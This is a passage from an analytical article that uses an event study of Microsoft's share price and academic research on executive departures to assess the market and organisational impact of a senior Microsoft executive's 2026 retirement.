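The calculation below uses Microsoft's closing prices from Stock Alarm, a price-tracking service. The S&P 500 figures come from WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 3/12/2026* (2026) and its report for Friday 13 March. The calculation uses an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.11, the figure for Microsoft in CapEdge's *Microsoft Corporation Share Price*.

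| | Thursday 12 March | Friday 13 March |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, previous close | $404.88 | $401.86 |
| Microsoft, close | $401.86 | $395.55 |
| Microsoft's return | −0.75% | −1.57% |
| S&P 500, previous close | 6,775.80 | 6,672.62 |
| S&P 500, close | 6,672.62 | 6,632.19 |
| Market's return | −1.52% | −0.61% |
| Expected return (1.11 × market's return) | −1.69% | −0.67% |
| **Abnormal return** | **+0.94%** | **−0.90%** |

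Microsoft's shares fell on the day of the announcement, but only about half as much as the market. They lost 0.75%, compared with the 1.69% expected given their beta. On Friday they did worse than expected, by nearly the same margin. The abnormal returns for the two days add up to practically zero, about +0.05%, or roughly $1.4 billion for a company then worth $3 trillion.

Even the sign of the total depends on the choice of beta. When there is too little earlier data to estimate alpha and beta, MacKinlay describes a shortcut that sets alpha at zero and beta at one, though he recommends it only when necessary. With those values, Microsoft gained 0.78% relative to the market on Thursday and lost 0.96% on Friday, a total of −0.19%. Thursday's result depends less on beta, since it stays positive with any beta above about 0.5.

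So there was no visible sell-off. But this is only informative if a loss of a plausible size would have shown up.

### How large a loss could go unnoticed

Microsoft's shares were volatile in early 2026. In the 35 trading days before the announcement, they rose or fell by more than 1% on 19 days and by more than 2% on 11, so an abnormal return of 0.9% in either direction was quite ordinary.

The usual measure of such variation is the standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical day's move away from the average. For those 35 days it was about 1.9%, excluding 29 January, when the shares fell 10% after Microsoft published its quarterly results. An event study removes the part of this variation that came from the market as a whole. Suppose that reduces the standard deviation to 1.5%. Researchers usually treat a movement as more than chance only if it is at least about two standard deviations,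 which here would be 3% in one day or a little over 4% across two.

An unexpected fall in Microsoft's market value of up to about $90 billion in one day, or nearly $130 billion over two, could have gone undetected. At the list price and the number of seats Microsoft reported in January, Microsoft 365 Copilot would take almost 17 years to bring in $90 billion in sales.

A more realistic loss would have been far too small to see in the share price. If investors had decided that Jha's exit would cost Microsoft $1 billion in profit every year, the company's value should have dropped by around $25 billion, or 0.8%, because the shares traded at about 25 times annual earnings at the time.

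The test is also less reliable when applied to a single company. Across hundreds of companies, good and bad luck tends to cancel out, and the average behaves predictably. MacKinlay's worked example uses 600 earnings announcements by 30 companies. A study of one company on one day has no other results to average with. Gelbach, Helland and Klick, in *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies*, checked the standard test on a broad set of American share prices from 2000 to 2007. For single companies, it did badly both at avoiding false alarms and at detecting real effects.

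They suggest a simpler test, which ranks the event day's abnormal return against those of earlier days and checks whether it falls among the worst 5%. A rough version for Microsoft, using plain returns, gives the same answer as before. On 8 of the previous 35 trading days, the shares fell by more than they did on 13 March, and on 10 of them they fell by more than they did on 12 March. The shares would have had to fall by about 5% to rank among the worst 5% of days.

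### War, oil and Adobe

Investors had bigger concerns that week than Microsoft's management. On 12 March, fears about the war with Iran pushed Brent crude oil as high as $101.59 a barrel, and shares fell around the world. On Friday, oil went back above $100, and new figures showed that a closely watched measure of American inflation had risen in January, before the war affected energy prices.

The formula is meant to account for news like this by subtracting the market's movement, but it works less well when that movement is large. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) show in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* that small errors in a figure like beta matter more on volatile days, because the formula multiplies them by a bigger number. On 12 March, an error of 0.1 in beta would have changed Microsoft's abnormal return by 0.15 percentage points. That change is small, but it matters because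 the expected effect of one executive's retirement is also small.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu's most striking example comes from the 2008 financial crisis. An earlier study had found large gains for companies connected to the incoming Treasury Secretary when his nomination became known. The market moved by more than 6% on several of the days involved. When they repeated the analysis using a portfolio of other shares that had closely tracked the connected companies beforehand, instead of relying on beta, the gains disappeared.

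A portfolio like that might be particularly useful for Friday 13 March, because the software industry had received bad news overnight. *Adobe’s longtime CEO to exit role amid AI disruption, shares fall* (Kachwala, 2026) reported that Shantanu Narayen, chief executive of the design software company Adobe for 18 years, would leave once it had found a successor. Adobe announced this after the market closed on Thursday, a few hours after Microsoft's announcement. Investors were already selling software shares because they feared that AI agents would replace the products, according to Reuters' *Adobe shares drop after CEO exit adds to AI-disruption concerns* (2026).

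Adobe's shares fell by 6% on Friday. Worries about the software industry may have led some investors to sell Microsoft too, which would explain part of its −0.90% that day. A comparison with the S&P 500 wouldn't account for this. Some investors may also have taken a day to decide that losing Jha was bad news. Prices alone can't separate these two effects. Thursday's evidence is clearer, and Microsoft's shares did better than expected that day.

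Looking at a longer period makes the effect of the announcement harder to isolate. Microsoft's shares were 12% below their pre-announcement price by 27 March and 4% above it by 17 April, so anyone could pick a date that suited their view of Jha. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu explain that, over months, small errors in the expected return add up and can exceed the effect being measured. They consider the standard method reliable over a few days when the timing of the events is more or less random. Even then, they treat the result for a single company as a case study and prefer to average over many companies.

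Even a perfectly precise event study would not isolate Jha's value to Microsoft. Investors learned of his retirement, his successors and the new reporting lines in the same memo, so the price reflects their view of all three together. They might have disliked losing him but welcomed a flatter organisation. Investors also react only to what they didn't already expect. Given Jha's age and long service, some large shareholders may have expected him to leave soon and had little reason to react on 12 March.

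Investors didn't treat the news of Jha's retirement as a disaster. For comparison, a disastrous day for the stock was 29 January, when Microsoft lost about $357 billion in market value.

### When an executive suddenly disappears

Other researchers study how a company's profits, rather than its share price, change when an executive is absent. Ordinary departures are poor evidence of an executive's effect. A board may dismiss a chief executive because sales are collapsing, or a successful one may retire at the top of a boom. In either case, profits would probably have changed whoever was in charge. Absences caused by illness are better evidence because they have less to do with how the business is doing.

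In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) used hospital and company records for 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012 to study how each firm's results changed as its chief executive spent more or less time in hospital. Because they compared each firm with itself under the same chief executive, they could rule out that their findings merely reflected good firms hiring good chief executives.

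Profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was in hospital. A 2012 version of the study, *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss*, also reported an effect on revenue. The effects were larger for younger chief executives, in growing or family-controlled firms, and in industries that depend heavily on skilled people. The strain of running a failing company could make someone ill, so the design isn't perfect, but it is much better than comparing companies before and after a resignation.

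The most relevant finding for Jha's case is that firms' performance did not suffer in a similar way when senior executives other than the chief executive went into hospital. An earlier paper by the same researchers, also called *Do CEOs Matter?* (2010), found a comparable pattern for deaths. Firms did worse after the death of a chief executive or a chief executive's close relative, but not after the death of a board member.

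The companies are too different to take this literally and conclude that Jha's departure should hardly have mattered because Nadella stayed.

The Danish firms were small and medium-sized, according to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches. In a firm of 50 people, a senior executive below the top might look after the accounts or a small sales team, and the boss can cover for a few weeks. Jha led tens of thousands of staff and ran products that brought in about 40% of Microsoft's revenue, so Nadella could not have covered for him in the same way. In some respects, Jha's job was closer to a chief executive's than to that of a senior executive in a small firm.

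If so, the results for chief executives may be a better guide, though some suggest a larger effect and others a smaller one. In Denmark, effects were larger at firms that were growing and at firms that depended on skilled engineers, and Microsoft fit both descriptions. But effects were smaller for executives near the end of their careers, as Jha was, and at firms that, like Microsoft, weren't family firms.

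A hospital stay also differs from a retirement because it is sudden and usually temporary. Managers may put off decisions until the boss comes back, which hurts the company only for a while. Microsoft knew the date of Jha's departure nearly four months ahead and could still ask him for advice afterwards, but he wasn't coming back to the job. The Danish figures therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of his departure on Microsoft.

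### Notice periods and successors

Long notice gives a company time to prepare, but it also leaves someone in charge who won't be there to see the results. Aktas, Boone and colleagues (2019), in *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies*, studied chief executives who had been diagnosed with a serious illness, or whose close relative had fallen ill or died. These executives were more likely to leave than others and had less time left in office. While they remained, their firms cut research and capital spending and distributed more cash.

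This is the best reason to worry about the 111 days between Jha's announcement and his leaving date. An executive with a few months left has little to gain from starting an expensive project or a fight with another division. But the comparison is loose. Grief and illness can make people cautious in ways that a planned retirement doesn't, and chief executives have much more control over a company's total spending than Jha had. His colleagues also knew when he was going, so they could take the long-term decisions themselves. Microsoft reorganised Copilot in March and much of his group in May, so it doesn't seem to have put off major changes until he left.

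Analysts blamed part of the fall in Adobe's shares on its failure to say when it would name a successor to its departing chief executive, Narayen, according to Reuters' *Adobe shares drop as CEO exit fans uncertainty over AI strategy* (2026). Narayen's record resembled Jha's, since he had turned Adobe's programs into subscriptions. Microsoft, by contrast, gave a date and named four people to take over, and its shares held up better than the market that day. Naming a successor might not have saved Adobe's share price, however, because Narayen ran the whole company and investors already doubted whether it could compete with AI image generators.

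### Do colleagues follow?

An executive's departure can also do harm if it leads others to leave. Hayes, Oyer and Schaefer (2006), in *Coworker Complementarity and the Stability of Top-Management Teams*, found that other top managers became markedly more likely to leave around the time a chief executive left.

When a long-serving chief executive left, the risk of departure rose more for long-serving managers than for newer ones. When a long-serving manager took over, newer managers were more affected. Hayes and colleagues think this is at least partly because people who have worked together for years work better with each other than with strangers, so when one leaves, the others have less reason to stay.

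Managers may also leave because a new chief executive wants to bring in their own people, or several may leave because the company is in trouble. Oyer told Stanford GSB (2004), the business school where he teaches, that chief executives hired from outside have a big effect on the top team, while "you don't see nearly as much overall cleaning of house" when an insider moves up.

Because Jha had served so long, this research suggests that his longest-serving colleagues were the most important to watch for further departures. All four of his successors were insiders, which should have kept departures down. Of the seven executives named in his memo, at least one, Roslansky, announced his exit within seven months.

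Roslansky fits the pattern only superficially. He also had long service, but he had worked under Jha for just nine months when Jha announced his retirement, which is hardly a long working partnership, if that is what matters. One departure out of seven also means little without knowing how many would have left anyway.

The pattern may have been stronger among lower-ranking managers who had worked on Office with Jha for decades. But Microsoft's voluntary retirement offer that spring would have led many long-serving employees to leave even if Jha had stayed, so a count of departures from his group couldn't show how many people left because of him.

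### A chief executive with more direct reports

Jha's retirement also meant that more people reported directly to Nadella, continuing a long trend. Guadalupe, Li and Wulf found in *Who Lives in the C-Suite?* (2014) that the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive had doubled in large American firms since the mid-1980s.

Most of the growth came from functional managers, who run one activity, such as finance or marketing, for the whole company. General managers, who run a business with its own products, accounted for less of it. In a 2012 version of the study, the researchers also found that general managers' pay fell as functional managers joined the top team. They took this as a sign that work was moving from the businesses to headquarters.

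Microsoft's change in 2026 only partly fit this pattern. Judson Althoff, who ran sales for the whole company, is a good example of a functional manager. But Lamanna and Davuluri ran product lines, and moved up because Nadella had removed the general manager above them. Clarke, who looked after shared engineering, was closer to a functional manager, especially after he became a chief technology officer in May.

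The number of people reporting directly to Nadella also grew less than the talk of flattening suggests. Roslansky already reported to him for LinkedIn, so the March plan added three direct reports and removed one. With Andreou, the net increase was three. When Roslansky left in October, LinkedIn's chief executive replaced him as a direct report.

This evidence doesn't show whether Scott Bickley is right that several leaders with narrower jobs would move faster than one. Guadalupe and colleagues studied who reported to the chief executive and how companies paid them, and a larger top team doesn't necessarily make quicker decisions. Their work does make it less likely that Nadella took on Jha's managers because something had gone wrong. Large companies had been adding people to the chief executive's team for decades, usually without a comparable executive leaving first.
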